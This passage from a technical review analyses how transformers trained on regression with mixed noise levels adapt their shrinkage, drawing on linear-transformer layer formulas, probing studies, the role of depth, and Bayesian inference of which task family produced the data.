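Õ( √((σ_min⁻⁴K³d² + log(1/ξ))/n) + (σ_max²/σ_min^(2/3)) · (log K/N)^(1/3) )

where σ_min and σ_max are the lowest and highest noise levels and Õ hides logarithmic factors. The first term is the cost of having a finite number of training sequences, and the second is the error of the construction itself. The result holds for N ≥ d/10 and for a transformer with O(σ_min⁻² log(N/σ_min)) layers and O(K) heads.

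For noise levels of 0.1 and 0.5, σ_min⁻⁴K³d² is 32 million. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the first term drops below 1 only after about 32 million training sequences. The decoder was trained on about 38 million if its training used two noise levels. So this bound is also too loose to predict the experimental result.

Theorem 23 also assumes that training finds the weights with the lowest training loss among all transformers of a given size, which is the hardest part of training. Actual training follows gradients from a random start and is not guaranteed to find those weights. The experiment is the only evidence here that training reaches a good solution, and the theorems do not establish which solution it reaches.

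### Whether the trained models use this method

There are good reasons to think that the trained models do not carry out the construction as written.

The trained encoder has no position markers. Bai and colleagues give it only x and y for each example, which together make 21 numbers. Its prediction therefore cannot depend on the order of the examples, and the encoder has no simple way to set aside a fixed group of them. The decoder also lacks position markers, but because it can only attend backwards, it could in principle learn to treat early and late examples differently.

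Holding out examples would also increase the error, because the construction never fits the final estimator to the whole context. If a model held out half of a 20-example context, it could do no better than ridge regression on 10 examples. Its error at σ = 0.1 would then be 0.52 instead of 0.11, according to the table above, which is far from what the published plot shows. Holding out just two examples would raise the error to about 0.17. A model that nearly matches ridge regression on all 20 examples must be using nearly all of them to fit w.

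Depth is also a problem. The paper's bound for a single ridge regression is about 2κ log(R/ε) layers, where R is the largest prediction the context allows, ε is the allowed error, and κ measures how unevenly the inputs vary. With 40 examples and the low-noise penalty, κ is typically about 32, so the construction needs about 300 layers to get predictions accurate to 1% of R. With 20 examples, it needs several thousand. This bound is for plain gradient descent, and the trained encoder, which has 12 layers, would need a faster method. Transformers can run such methods. For example, *Transformers Can Implement Preconditioned Richardson Iteration for In-Context Gaussian Kernel Regression* (2026) deals with an iteration that rescales the problem to converge in fewer steps.

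The first two objections would not apply to a form of validation that uses the data more efficiently. A model could estimate how well each penalty predicts unseen labels, then fit w to the whole context with the best one. Statisticians routinely do this with cross-validation, which uses each example in turn as a test case. The predictions would be very close to those of Bayesian averaging, so Bai and colleagues' error curves could not show which method the model uses.

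The two methods are in fact closely related. By the chain rule of probability, the marginal likelihood of a noise level is

p(y₁, …, y_N) = p(y₁) · p(y₂ | y₁) · … · p(y_N | y₁, …, y_{N−1})

with the inputs left out of the notation. Each factor measures how well that noise level predicts the next label from the earlier ones. Bayesian averaging therefore amounts to a running validation in which each example first serves as a test and then joins the data for fitting. A decoder already trains to predict each label from the earlier ones, so this may be a natural computation for it to learn, though nobody has shown that it does.

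Work on other tasks gives the Bayesian account some support. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) applies it to transformers trained on Markov chains of different orders, where the order is the number of past symbols that affect the next one. In this account, the model's output is a mixture of the predictions for each order, weighted by marginal likelihood, which favours the lowest order that explains the context. The account assumes that training has reached the Bayes-optimal predictor, so it explains which output to expect but not how the transformer computes it.

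Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026), in *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, trained small transformers on functions over a small set of symbols, with each function drawn from one of two classes, and compared the models' output probabilities with the exact posterior. In one comparison, the class probabilities implied by the outputs were off by less than 0.001 on average, so the model was evidently blending the classes in nearly the right proportions. But a model trained on a mixture failed to tell the classes apart when they differed by an arithmetic rule and the symbols changed meaning in every sequence. The functions were also discrete and free of noise, so the result does not carry over directly to regression.

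One way to distinguish the two accounts in regression would be to train with some noise levels more common than others, for instance with low noise in 90% of sequences. Bayesian weights include the prior probability of each noise level, so they would favour low noise whenever the context is ambiguous, while validation would not, because it depends only on the context. The difference would be largest at about 10 to 20 examples, where the noise level is still uncertain but the choice of penalty already matters.

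### Looking for a noise estimate inside the model

Error curves show that the model's shrinkage responds to the noise level, but the model could achieve this without storing an estimate of σ, for example by blending several estimators. To find out whether it stores one, researchers would have to probe the hidden states for the noise level, or change those states and observe the effect on predictions.

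As of late 2026, no published study appears to have isolated an estimate of the noise variance inside a softmax transformer trained on mixed noise levels, though several address closely related questions.

In the closest study, *Grounding latent algorithm routing in transformer reasoning*, Zhang and Ma (2026) trained decoder-only transformers with 44 million to 612 million parameters on regression problems written out as text, with 24 dimensions and 32 examples. The problems came in three pairs of types: sparse or dense weights, clean or heavy-tailed noise, and global or local structure. Each type favours a different standard method. For example, ridge regression suits clean noise, while Huber regression, which limits the influence of outliers, suits heavy-tailed noise.

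A probe on the middle layers of the 306-million-parameter model could predict which method suited the context, with an AUC of 0.91 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). A probe trained on shuffled labels scored 0.51. Zhang and Ma then used activation patching to copy only the part of the hidden state that carried this information from one context into the model's run on another. The output moved closest to the method that suited the source context in 74% of cases, compared with 13 to 25% for control patches, and the quality of the answers hardly fell. The model therefore seems to use this information when it produces its answer.

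This is good evidence that a transformer can represent something about the kind of problem it is given, but weaker evidence about noise. The probing and patching scores are averages over all three pairs, so they do not show how well the method works for noise alone. Heavy-tailed noise also differs from clean noise in shape, so a model could distinguish the two by detecting a few outliers, without estimating a variance.

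The paper's error tables also conflict on this pair. In one table, Huber regression has an error of 0.182 on clean noise and 0.162 on heavy-tailed noise, an average of 0.172. Another table lists that average as 0.207, although the two tables agree on the averages for the other three methods. The 306-million-parameter transformer has an error of 0.173, so if the lower figure for Huber regression is correct, a single fixed method does as well as the transformer on this pair, and adapting to the noise brings no visible benefit.

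Probing alone would not be enough, because a probe finds whatever combination of hidden-state values best predicts its target, and the rest of the network may not use that combination. In *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026), probes could recover the evidence for a rule from the hidden states, but shifting the states along the probes' directions had no effect on the behaviour being studied. Those directions were almost perpendicular to the ones along which the hidden states varied with the evidence, with cosines of 0.03 to 0.06.

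A probe can also miss information that a model encodes. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) examines TabPFN, a transformer that makes predictions for a whole table of data in context. Probes could recover a function's coefficients within a single fit but failed on a different fit, so the model apparently does not encode coefficients in one fixed way. If a regression transformer encoded its estimate of the noise level differently in each context, a probe trained across many contexts could fail to find it.

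Other studies of hidden states use tasks in which the model has no noise level to infer. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) removes attention heads one at a time from small transformers that track exact posteriors, and finds that a single head in the first layer matters far more than any other. The study of Gaussian kernel regression reads out predictions at each layer and finds that they get closer to kernel ridge regression in deeper layers, but it trains its models at one noise level, so the penalty can be a constant. How a model selects the right rule from context is also an open question for models of short symbol sequences, according to *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (2026).

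When noise levels are mixed, a probe that seems to decode σ may be detecting only the spread of the labels, which increases with the noise. A convincing test would have to control for this, and comparing contexts with equal label variance would remove most of the problem. Researchers could then patch the suspected noise estimate from a noisy context into a clean one. If the model uses the estimate as ridge regression would, its predictions should shrink, most strongly in the directions where the inputs vary least.

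Linear transformers are simpler, so they are easier to study first. Vladymyrov and colleagues trained them on data with mixed noise levels and analysed the computation in each layer.

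## How linear transformers adjust their estimate to the noise

Researchers can write each layer of a linear transformer as a short formula and study its terms one by one. Vladymyrov and colleagues did this for models trained on mixed noise levels and found that the models adapt to the noise through two coefficients, which make shrinkage depend on the size of the labels. Models without those coefficients did no better than ridge regression with one fixed penalty.

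### The problem and the models

The problems have 10 dimensions and 20 examples per context. Weights and inputs come from N(0, I), so the best penalty at a known noise level is σ². In one set of experiments, σ is uniform between 0 and σmax, which ranges from 0 to 7. In another, σ comes from {1, 3} or {1, 3, 5}. These problems are much noisier than Bai and colleagues' problem. The noiseless part of a label has an average variance of 10, so at σ = 5 the noise variance is 2.5 times the signal variance.

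Each position holds one (x, y) pair, and the query has a zero in place of its label. The models have one to seven layers with a single head each, and train for 200,000 steps with 2,048 sequences per step. The results are the best of five runs. The three versions are a full model with unrestricted weight matrices, a diagonal model, and a more restricted diagonal model called GD++.

The baselines are three kinds of ridge regression, all solved exactly:

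- *Constant* uses one penalty for every context, tuned to the training mixture.
- *Estimated* fits least squares, divides the sum of squared residuals by N − d, and uses the result as σ².
- *Tuned* does the same, but also multiplies the estimate by a constant and caps it, with both numbers tuned to the mixture.

### What a linear layer computes

Write eᵢ = (xᵢ, yᵢ) for the contents of position i. Without softmax, a head's update is

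Δeᵢ = Σⱼ (eⱼᵀA eᵢ) B eⱼ = B (Σⱼ eⱼeⱼᵀ) A eᵢ

where A combines the query and key matrices and B is the value matrix. The sum in brackets runs over the context and is the same for every i. A layer therefore multiplies the contents of every position by one shared matrix, which depends on the context, and a stack of layers multiplies several such matrices together. The query starts as (x∗, 0), so whatever ends up in its label slot is a linear function of x∗.

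The idea behind Theorem 4.1 is that every layer of a linear transformer holds an implicit linear model with some weight vector wˡ. After layer l, the query's label slot holds −wˡ·x∗, and the transformer's prediction is the negative of this, wˡ·x∗. Each context label slot holds a multiple of yᵢ, minus wˡ·xᵢ, which is something like a residual. Because the prediction is linear in x∗, a linear transformer cannot fit a curved function such as the square of an input coordinate, however deep it is. But wˡ can depend nonlinearly on the labels, which adapting to noise requires.

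In the diagonal model, A and B are diagonal and treat all input coordinates alike, so each contains two numbers, one for x and one for y. Their products give four coefficients per layer:

xᵢ ← xᵢ + ω_xx XᵀX xᵢ + ω_xy yᵢ Xᵀy

yᵢ ← yᵢ + ω_yx (Xᵀy)·xᵢ + ω_yy ‖y‖² yᵢ

Here X and y stand for the values that enter the layer, not the original data. The query changes by the same rule but does not contribute to the sums. In a poster on the work, Vladymyrov and colleagues give each coefficient a role:

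- ω_yx takes a gradient step.
- ω_xx preconditions the inputs, meaning that it rescales them so that later gradient steps converge faster.
- ω_yy rescales the prediction by an amount that depends on the noise.
- ω_xy adjusts the size of the gradient step to the noise.

Four coefficients in A and B describe each layer of a diagonal model, so a seven-layer model has 28. Extra heads add little, because their effects sum into the same four coefficients. With only one head, the coefficients must also satisfy ω_xx ω_yy = ω_xy ω_yx.

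### GD++ and why it cannot adapt

GD++ keeps only ω_yx and ω_xx. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*. They trained linear attention layers on noiseless regression and found that a single layer almost exactly matched one step of gradient descent. Deeper models did better than plain gradient descent because they also transformed the inputs at each layer.

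The transformation evens out the eigenvalues of XᵀX. With a negative ω_xx = −γ, an eigenvalue s becomes s(1 − γs)². If γ is a third of the inverse of the largest eigenvalue, that eigenvalue shrinks to 4/9 of its size while the smallest hardly change. After a few layers all the eigenvalues are nearly equal, and one gradient step then solves the problem. Vladymyrov and colleagues prove that GD++ can reach accuracy ε in about log κ + log log(1/ε) layers, where κ is the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest. This is as fast as a second-order method such as Newton's. In their noiseless experiments, the error of trained GD++ models fell from about 0.3 with two layers to 10⁻⁴ with four and below 10⁻¹¹ with seven.

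In *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*, Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues (2025) give independent evidence that training finds this rule. They trained linear transformers to fill in missing blocks of matrices with little or no noise. One head per layer was enough, and the weight matrices became nearly diagonal and matched this update. They argue that the rule is closer to the Newton–Schulz method for inverting a matrix than to gradient descent.

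On mixed noise, though, GD++ cannot adapt to the noise however it is trained, because its prediction is always linear in y. The prediction is linear because the inputs change in a way that depends only on X and the label slots change in proportion to the labels.

Given the inputs, the labels have covariance XXᵀ + E[σ²]I, where E[σ²] is the average noise variance in the mixture. The best predictor linear in y is therefore ridge regression with λ = E[σ²]. For σmax = 5, this is 25/3, the correct penalty for a noise level of about 2.9. This calculation explains why GD++ must act as if every context had the same middling noise level, as Vladymyrov and colleagues observed.

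### Results

The table gives each method's excess loss over ridge regression with the true σ, so lower is better.

| Method | σmax = 3 | σmax = 4 | σmax = 5 | σmax = 7 | {1, 3} | {1, 3, 5} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge, constant | 0.161 | 0.265 | 0.365 | 0.530 | 0.222 | 0.422 |
| Ridge, estimated | 0.034 | 0.053 | 0.068 | 0.092 | 0.051 | 0.084 |
| Ridge, tuned | 0.023 | 0.037 | 0.049 | 0.068 | 0.021 | 0.054 |
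| GD++, 7 layers | 0.161 | 0.265 | 0.344 | 0.530 | 0.222 | 0.422 |
| Diagonal, 2 layers | 0.188 | 0.219 | 0.242 | 0.259 | 0.201 | 0.246 |
| Diagonal, 4 layers | 0.041 | 0.050 | 0.059 | 0.073 | 0.043 | 0.062 |
| Diagonal, 7 layers | 0.027 | 0.040 | 0.047 | 0.059 | 0.018 | 0.046 |
| Full, 4 layers | 0.038 | 0.052 | 0.065 | 0.076 | 0.032 | 0.061 |
| Full, 5 layers | 0.026 | 0.038 | 0.048 | 0.065 | 0.016 | 0.048 |
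| Full, 7 layers | 0.025 | 0.035 | 0.047 | 0.057 | 0.010 | 0.035 |

These losses appear to be half the squared error, because for one layer and no noise the reported loss is 1.77 and the exact minimum mean squared error is 110/31, or 3.55. In the same units, ridge regression with the true σ has a loss of roughly 1.5 at σmax = 5. The losses of the seven-layer full and diagonal models are within about 3% of that value, while using a constant penalty raises the loss by about 24%.

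GD++ gives almost the same results as ridge regression with a constant penalty. The one visible difference, at σmax = 5, can't be a real advantage, because no predictor linear in the labels can beat the best constant penalty on average. The difference probably comes from sampling or tuning.

The full and diagonal models adapt to the noise. With four layers, both beat the estimated baseline from σmax = 4 upward. Vladymyrov and colleagues say that models with five or more layers match or exceed the tuned baseline, but in their table this holds only from about σmax = 5. At σmax = 3, the tuned baseline is still slightly better than even the seven-layer models.

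They also describe two-layer models at σmax = 5 as modelling a single noise level, like GD++. But the two-layer diagonal model scores 0.242 in the table, well below 0.365, the best score a linear function of the labels can achieve, so it must already be responding to the noise.

The comparison with exact ridge regression puts the transformers at a disadvantage in one way, because they have no operation for inverting a matrix. An iterative version of the estimated baseline needs about 100 gradient steps to converge, while the transformers use fewer than 10 layers.

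In another way the comparison is easy, because the tuned baseline is not the best possible predictor. For σ in {1, 3}, the Bayes-optimal predictor is the weighted average of two ridge predictions described earlier, with penalties of 1 and 9. By an approximate calculation, a predictor that computed those weights from the least-squares residuals alone would score about 0.009, less than half the tuned baseline's 0.021. The Bayes-optimal predictor must do at least as well. The seven-layer full model scores 0.010, close to the calculated 0.009. The seven-layer diagonal model scores 0.018, which is better than the tuned baseline but not close to optimal.

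### How ω_yy shrinks the prediction

Consider a layer in which only ω_yy is nonzero. It multiplies every label slot, including the query's, by the same factor:

1 + ω_yy ‖y‖²

If ω_yy is negative, the prediction shrinks, and it shrinks more when the sum of squared labels is larger. This is the right direction because noise increases that sum, and the ideal factor, roughly N/(N + σ²), falls as the noise rises.

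The squared norm of the raw labels, ‖y‖², is a poor measure of the noise because it also depends on the length of the task's weight vector w. With 10 dimensions and 20 examples, ‖y‖² averages 20 × (10 + σ²), which is 220 at σ = 1 and 380 at σ = 3. The 10 is the average of ‖w‖², which varies across tasks with a standard deviation of about 4.5. A task with σ = 1 and ‖w‖² = 18 has the same expected ‖y‖² as a task with σ = 3 and ‖w‖² = 10.

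This problem is smaller if the model fits first and rescales later. By Theorem 4.1, the label slots hold the residuals of the current linear model after the gradient steps. After a complete least-squares fit, the sum of their squares would average (N − d)σ², which is 10 at σ = 1 and 90 at σ = 3, regardless of the length of w. The query's slot holds the prediction, so a rescaling layer after the gradient steps shrinks the prediction according to the size of the residuals.

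Even then, with only 10 surplus examples, a noise variance estimated from the residuals has a standard deviation of 45% of the true variance. This imprecision is a large part of why estimated ridge regression gets worse as σmax grows, and why capping the estimate helps.

### How ω_xy shortens the gradient step

The coefficient ω_xy changes only the inputs, so it affects the prediction through later layers. Take a first layer with only ω_xy and a second with only ω_yx. The first layer replaces each input by

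xᵢ + ω_xy yᵢ Xᵀy

and leaves the query alone, because its label slot is still zero. The second layer takes a gradient step with the changed inputs, and the query's slot becomes

ω_yx Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ + ω_xy yᵢ Xᵀy)·x∗ = ω_yx (1 + ω_xy ‖y‖²) (Xᵀy)·x∗

Without the first layer, the result would be ω_yx (Xᵀy)·x∗, an ordinary gradient step of size −ω_yx. The first layer multiplies the step size by 1 + ω_xy‖y‖², so larger labels shorten the step if ω_xy is negative.

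Vladymyrov and colleagues reach a slightly different formula that replaces ‖y‖² with the sum of squared least-squares residuals. They split each label into a fitted part and a residual, then drop the fitted part's effect on the inputs to simplify the algebra. The exact factor contains both parts. Larger residuals shorten the step, but in this two-layer example so does a longer w, as with ω_yy. The model again has to subtract a fit from the labels before it can respond mainly to noise. The query's slot is then no longer zero, so the query's input changes too and the formula gets more complicated.

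A shorter step reduces overfitting for the same reason that stopping gradient descent early does. *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan, 2025) shows this for a simplified deep linear transformer trained at one noise level. On inputs from N(0, I), a model with L layers learns to take L gradient steps with the best single step size, which is smaller when the noise is greater. Training fixes that step size for every context, whereas ω_xy lets the step size differ between contexts while the weights stay the same.

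The same coefficient, ω_xy, also gives the model something like momentum, a technique in which each gradient step keeps part of the direction of earlier steps. It writes the gradient direction into the input slots, where later layers can use it again. The resulting update has the general form of gradient descent with momentum, but with context-dependent matrices in place of the usual constants.

All this follows from the formula for a layer. The failure of GD++, which lacks both terms, is evidence that trained models depend on them, but the comparison does not show how much each term contributes. The full models may also work differently from the diagonal ones, despite similar errors. The full models' weight matrices are mostly diagonal, with what looks like a low-rank part added. When Vladymyrov and colleagues computed a prediction after each layer at σmax = 5, the diagonal model's early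 layers suited high noise, and its later layers improved predictions most at low noise. The full model's predictions improved at low noise first.

### Two noise levels, and a third

Theorem 5.2 shows that two layers can be enough when there are only two noise levels and the context is very long. The inputs come from N(0, I/N), so XᵀX approaches the identity as N grows, and the best estimate of w approaches Xᵀy/(1 + σ²).

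1. The first layer uses only ω_yx. It takes one gradient step of size η, which gives the estimate ηXᵀy.
2. Each input is tiny in this scaling, so the labels consist almost entirely of noise and ‖y‖²/N approaches σ².
3. The second layer uses only ω_yy. It multiplies the estimate by 1 + ω_yy Nσ².

The result is optimal if η(1 + ω_yy Nσ²) = 1/(1 + σ²) at both noise levels. These two equations are linear in the unknowns η and ηω_yy N and always have a solution. Like Bai and colleagues' first two theorems, this one shows only that suitable weights exist.

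The construction applies a factor that is affine in σ² (a constant plus a multiple of σ²), while the ideal factor is a curve. It works for two noise levels because a straight line can pass through any two points. An idealized example, not from the paper, shows what happens with a third noise level. Suppose XᵀX = NI with N = 20 and the second layer estimates σ² exactly.

| σ | Ideal factor, 20/(20 + σ²) | Line fitted to σ = 1 and 3 | Best line for all three |
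|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.952 | 0.952 | 0.901 |
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.690 | 0.745 |
| 5 | 0.444 | 0.164 | 0.433 |

The line through the first two levels shrinks the estimate far too much at σ = 5, raising the expected squared error in w by about 32%. Beyond σ = 5.5 it would reverse the sign of the prediction. No line can match all three levels, because the ideal curve is convex and a line meets it at most twice. An exact match therefore needs more layers, whose combined factor can include higher powers of σ².

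Training on all three levels would produce a compromise, however, and the one in the last column raises the average error by less than 1%. So the number of noise levels is probably not the main reason that depth helps in the experiments. Consistent with this, the two-layer diagonal model scores 0.201 on {1, 3}, where the theorem would allow a perfect match in the limit, and 0.246 on {1, 3, 5}. Both scores drop by about half with a third layer. With 20 examples, XᵀX is far from a multiple of the identity and the labels are far from pure noise, so two layers are too few even for two levels.

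### Selection or tuning

These models perform in-context algorithm selection as Bai and colleagues define it. Post-ICL validation compares several candidates, whereas the diagonal model computes one estimate and adjusts it by an amount that varies smoothly with the labels. Vladymyrov and colleagues call this quite different from traditional model selection. When σ is uniform on an interval, there is no list of candidates to select from, so "tuning the penalty" is a better description than "selection".

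When the training noise levels are discrete, a Bayes-optimal predictor and one that estimates σ² on a continuous scale can behave differently at noise levels outside the training mixture. A Bayes-optimal predictor for {1, 3} assumes that every context has σ = 1 or σ = 3. At σ = 2, the residuals would favour σ = 3 over σ = 1 in about four contexts out of five, so the predictor would usually shrink its estimate too much. At σ = 5, it would apply the penalty for σ = 3 and shrink too little. The predictor that estimates σ² on a continuous scale would do better at both noise levels.

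Vladymyrov and colleagues found such a contrast when they trained on noise levels {1, 3}. The full model had lower error at those levels, but the diagonal model extrapolated better to levels it had not seen. They suggest that bad local minima or a basic difference between the models could explain the gap in error. Another possible explanation, which the error profiles alone can't confirm, is that the full model came closer to selecting between the two known levels while the diagonal model tuned its shrinkage continuously. If so, the full model's poor extrapolation would not be a defect of its training, because the Bayes-optimal predictor for {1, 3} would also extrapolate poorly.

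With {1, 3, 5}, the full model's error fluctuates more from one noise level to the next, which again suggests a less smooth rule. The paper says this extra complexity did not improve the loss, but its table lists losses of 0.035 for the full model and 0.046 for the diagonal model at seven layers.

"Selection" is a better term when the candidates are different kinds of estimator. In *Adaptive Mean Estimation by In-Context Learning*, Eppert, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026) study the task of estimating a distribution's centre from a context of n numbers, where the distribution is either Gaussian or uniform. For Gaussian data, the best estimator is the sample mean, with a squared error of order 1/n. For uniform data, the mid-range, which is halfway between the smallest and largest values, has a squared error of order 1/n². Their model has a gate that infers the distribution and weights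 two estimators accordingly. They prove that training in two stages, with some parameters held fixed, makes one estimator approach the mean and the other the mid-range, and trains the gate to give more weight to the right one.

Even a gate of this kind outputs a weighted average, as does the Bayes-optimal predictor. *In-Context Occam's Razor* shows that the optimum for noiseless regression, when w may use all the dimensions or only half of them, is a posterior-weighted average of two least-squares solutions. With more noise, it takes more examples for one component to dominate such an average. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) studies a transformer on three kinds of regression function, and the posterior weight on the wrong kinds falls more slowly with each example as the noise level rises from 0.1 to 0.5.

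### When extra layers help

Depth helps these models in two ways, one of which is numerical. Even without noise, one gradient step cannot correct for the differences between the eigenvalues of XᵀX, but more layers can. Bordelon and colleagues find that this benefit disappears for very long contexts when the input distribution is fixed, because one step is then enough. A context with only twice as many examples as dimensions is much too short for one step to be enough.

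The layers also adapt the estimate to the noise, and a comparison with GD++ separates this from the effect of gradient steps and preconditioning, which both models share. At σmax = 5, the loss of GD++ stops falling after three layers, at 0.344. The diagonal model's loss is 0.118 at three layers, 0.059 at four and 0.047 at seven. The layers after the third therefore reduce the loss only in the model whose shrinkage depends on the labels.

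Raj and Reddy (2026), in *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?*, explain more generally what depth is for. They compare shallow and deep models under a fixed budget, the total number of summary statistics that attention may collect from the context. A one-layer model's statistics must all be chosen in advance, whereas a deep model can use the first few to select the next. Raj and Reddy call this adaptive inference, and in their theory depth helps only if the early results change which later statistics are useful.

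With a Gaussian prior on w and a known noise level, the model can plan all its measurements from the start, because the remaining uncertainty about w depends on which directions it has measured, not on the results. Experiments with trained models were consistent with this. With equal budgets, a deep model, a one-layer model with feed-forward blocks, and a one-layer model without them all reached about the same loss.

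Raj and Reddy then designed a prior for which the early results do matter. It has 256 possible weight vectors, one for each leaf of a binary tree with eight levels of branching. Each branching point has its own coordinate. A weight vector is nonzero only at the coordinates on the path to its leaf, and the sign of each one gives the direction of the next turn. A model can therefore use its measurement of the first coordinate to choose which of the next two to measure. On this prior, the deep model beat both one-layer models once the budget exceeded about three statistics, although it did worse than the simple strategy of following the path one turn at a time. Depth also helped in conventional linear and softmax attention, though losses were higher overall.

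Raj and Reddy supported this explanation with an intervention. They ran the deep model on a context from one leaf and recorded its keys, which determine what each layer measures. They then inserted those keys into a run on a context from another leaf. The loss rose sharply when the paths to the two leaves split early and the replacement started at an early layer. It hardly changed when the leaves were close together or the replacement started late.

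The noise level is fixed in these experiments, so the models never have to infer it, and the results do not apply directly to mixed noise levels. Depth is useless for Gaussian priors when the uncertainty about w does not depend on the labels, and an unknown σ breaks that condition. This would not by itself make depth necessary, because one attention layer could compute both Xᵀy and ‖y‖², and a feed-forward block could then use ‖y‖² to shrink Xᵀy. A linear transformer has no feed-forward blocks, so it needs at least one more attention layer to multiply the two.

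## Inferring which family of functions produced the data

In the mixed-noise experiments, every label came from a dense linear function, and the model only had to work out how much to shrink its estimate. The kind of function can also vary from one sequence to the next. A task family is a class of tasks with its own prior, such as linear functions in which most weights are zero. A model trained on several families has to infer from the context which one produced the data.

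As with noise levels, the Bayes-optimal predictor blends the predictions for each possible family. How much this differs from picking one family depends on how many in-context examples it takes to identify the family.

### Regression or classification

Bai and colleagues trained one transformer on both linear regression, where labels are real numbers, and linear classification, where labels take only two values. The model did about as well as least squares on regression contexts and about as well as logistic regression on classification contexts. Logistic regression, the standard method for binary labels, models the probability that y = 1 as 1/(1 + exp(−w·x)) and picks the w that makes the observed labels most probable.

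They also construct a transformer by hand that can do this, using a mechanism they call pre-ICL testing. Where post-ICL validation fits several estimators and then compares them, pre-ICL testing examines the context first and decides from a summary statistic which estimator to apply. For this problem the statistic is

Ψ = (1/N) Σᵢ ψ(yᵢ)

where ψ(y) equals 1 when y is exactly 0 or 1 and falls linearly to 0 at a small distance δ from either value. If all the labels are binary, Ψ is 1. If they come from a standard Gaussian distribution and δ = 0.1, Ψ averages about 0.06.

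A single attention layer with six heads computes Ψ exactly. The graph of ψ has two triangular peaks with three corners each, and each head can supply one corner because the attention used here sets negative inner products to zero. The complete transformer needs O(log(1/ε)) layers. It comes within ε of logistic regression whenever all labels are 0 or 1, and with high probability within ε of least squares when the label distribution is not concentrated near those two values.

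Bai and colleagues call this a toy problem, and it is about as easy as inferring a family can be. A label with a continuous distribution has zero probability of being exactly 0 or 1, so the first label is enough to identify the family. The test doesn't use the inputs or fit a model. By comparison, distinguishing a noise level of 0.1 from one of 0.5 in 20 dimensions took about 20 examples.

No such shortcut exists for most pairs of families. One example is dense and sparse linear functions whose weight vectors have the same norm. With inputs from N(0, I), a label w·x has variance ‖w‖² whichever entries of w are zero, so the family can be inferred only from how the labels relate to the inputs. Bai and colleagues construct one test that uses the inputs, a check for linear correlation, but they use it to decide whether the signal is strong enough to be worth a prediction.

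### A prior with two peaks

Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023), in *In-Context Learning Through the Bayesian Prism*, chose a mixture of two task families for which they could compute the exact posterior mean. Both families consist of noiseless linear functions with d = 10. The first weight is 3 in one family and −3 in the other, and the remaining nine weights come from N(0, 1) in both. Half the training sequences come from each family. The model is a 12-layer GPT-style transformer, trained for 500,000 steps with a curriculum like that of Garg and colleagues.

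The transformer was compared with three predictors: the posterior mean for each of the two families alone and the posterior mean for their mixture. On contexts from either family, the transformer's error almost exactly matched that of the mixture's posterior mean. The weights implied by the transformer's predictions were also nearly identical to the mixture's posterior mean at every context length.

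Short contexts make it easy to tell a model that blends the two families from one that always commits to a single family. With no examples, the mixture's best guess for the first weight is 0, which gives an average squared error of 9 in that weight. A predictor that committed to one family at random would be right half the time and off by 6 the other half, for an average squared error of 18.

A few examples usually resolve this ambiguity. By a rough calculation, a typical context multiplies the odds in favour of the true family by about 3 after one example, 30 after two and 800 after three. After that, the mixture and the predictor for the true family are practically the same, and only nine ordinary weights remain to be estimated. The experiment therefore tests blending on only the first two or three examples, though the close match there is good evidence of it.

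Only the tenth example completely rules out the wrong family, because nine free weights can fit nine noiseless labels whatever the sign of the first weight. Until then, the predictor for the wrong family has to distort the other nine weights to make up for a first weight that is off by 6, which explains why its error kept growing as Panwar and colleagues gave it more examples.

### Whether recognition is a separate step

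Panwar and colleagues argue from this match that a Bayesian predictor recognises and solves the task with a single formula, in which the weights on the families and the predictions within each family change together as examples arrive. It therefore doesn't need the two steps in a common account, where a model first recognises the task and then solves it. On this view, "algorithm selection", Bai and colleagues' description, is an unnecessary extra idea.

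Inferring the family overlaps with fitting a function within it. A family's marginal likelihood depends on how well it predicts each label from the earlier ones, so a predictor cannot score a family without also fitting it. By the time it has identified the family, it has done much of the fitting. The division into families is also partly a matter of description. Panwar and colleagues' mixture could equally be described as a single family whose prior has two peaks, and the Bayes-optimal predictions would be the same.

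But a match in outputs cannot show that the trained model has no separate recognition step. The formula multiplies each prediction by a weight and sums the results, and a program could easily compute the weights in one place and the predictions in another. In pre-ICL testing, for example, recognition needs one layer and no fitting. There is also some evidence of separation in trained models, since the part of the hidden state that Zhang and Ma copied between contexts carried something like a classification of the problem. The two-peak experiment does rule out a hard choice of family made early in the context.

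Panwar and colleagues extended the test to mixtures of two or three kinds of linear task: dense regression, sparse regression, and sign-vector regression, in which every weight is 1 or −1. Some mixtures also included small neural networks or decision trees. When given contexts from any one family, the model trained on the mixture did about as well as a model trained on that family alone.

This is weaker evidence for Bayesian prediction than the two-peak result, because it compares the model with another transformer. For example, if w is a sign vector in 20 dimensions, it has about a million possible values, and with probability 1 a single noiseless label fits only one of them. An ideal predictor could therefore identify w after one example, but it would have to search through about a million candidates. A transformer may well do worse than that, and two transformers that were equally inaccurate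 would still match. The comparison does show that adding families to the training mixture reduces the model's accuracy on each one only slightly.

### How fast the uncertainty about the family falls

Wakayama and Suzuki take up the rate of identification in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*. They start by splitting the risk, meaning a model's average squared error on the noiseless function value, into two parts:

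risk = E[(ŷ − ŷ_Bayes)²] + E[Var(f(x∗) | context)]

The first part, the Bayes gap, is the excess error described earlier. It depends on the model, and better training can reduce it. The second part, the posterior variance, is the error of the Bayes-optimal predictor. No model can reduce it, but on average it falls as the context grows.

With two families, the posterior variance splits further. Let family k have posterior probability pₖ, and let its own posterior for f(x∗) have mean mₖ and variance vₖ. Then

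Var(f(x∗) | context) = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + p₁p₂(m₁ − m₂)²

The first two terms measure uncertainty about the function within its family. The last term measures the uncertainty added by not knowing the family. It approaches zero as one family's probability approaches 1, and it is zero when the two families predict the same value.

Wakayama and Suzuki's Theorem 3.3 bounds that price. Suppose there are T families and the true one has prior probability π. After N examples, the expected posterior variance is at most

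R_N + 5B² · [ ((1 − π)/π) · exp(−DN/2) + (T − 1) · exp(−CN) ]

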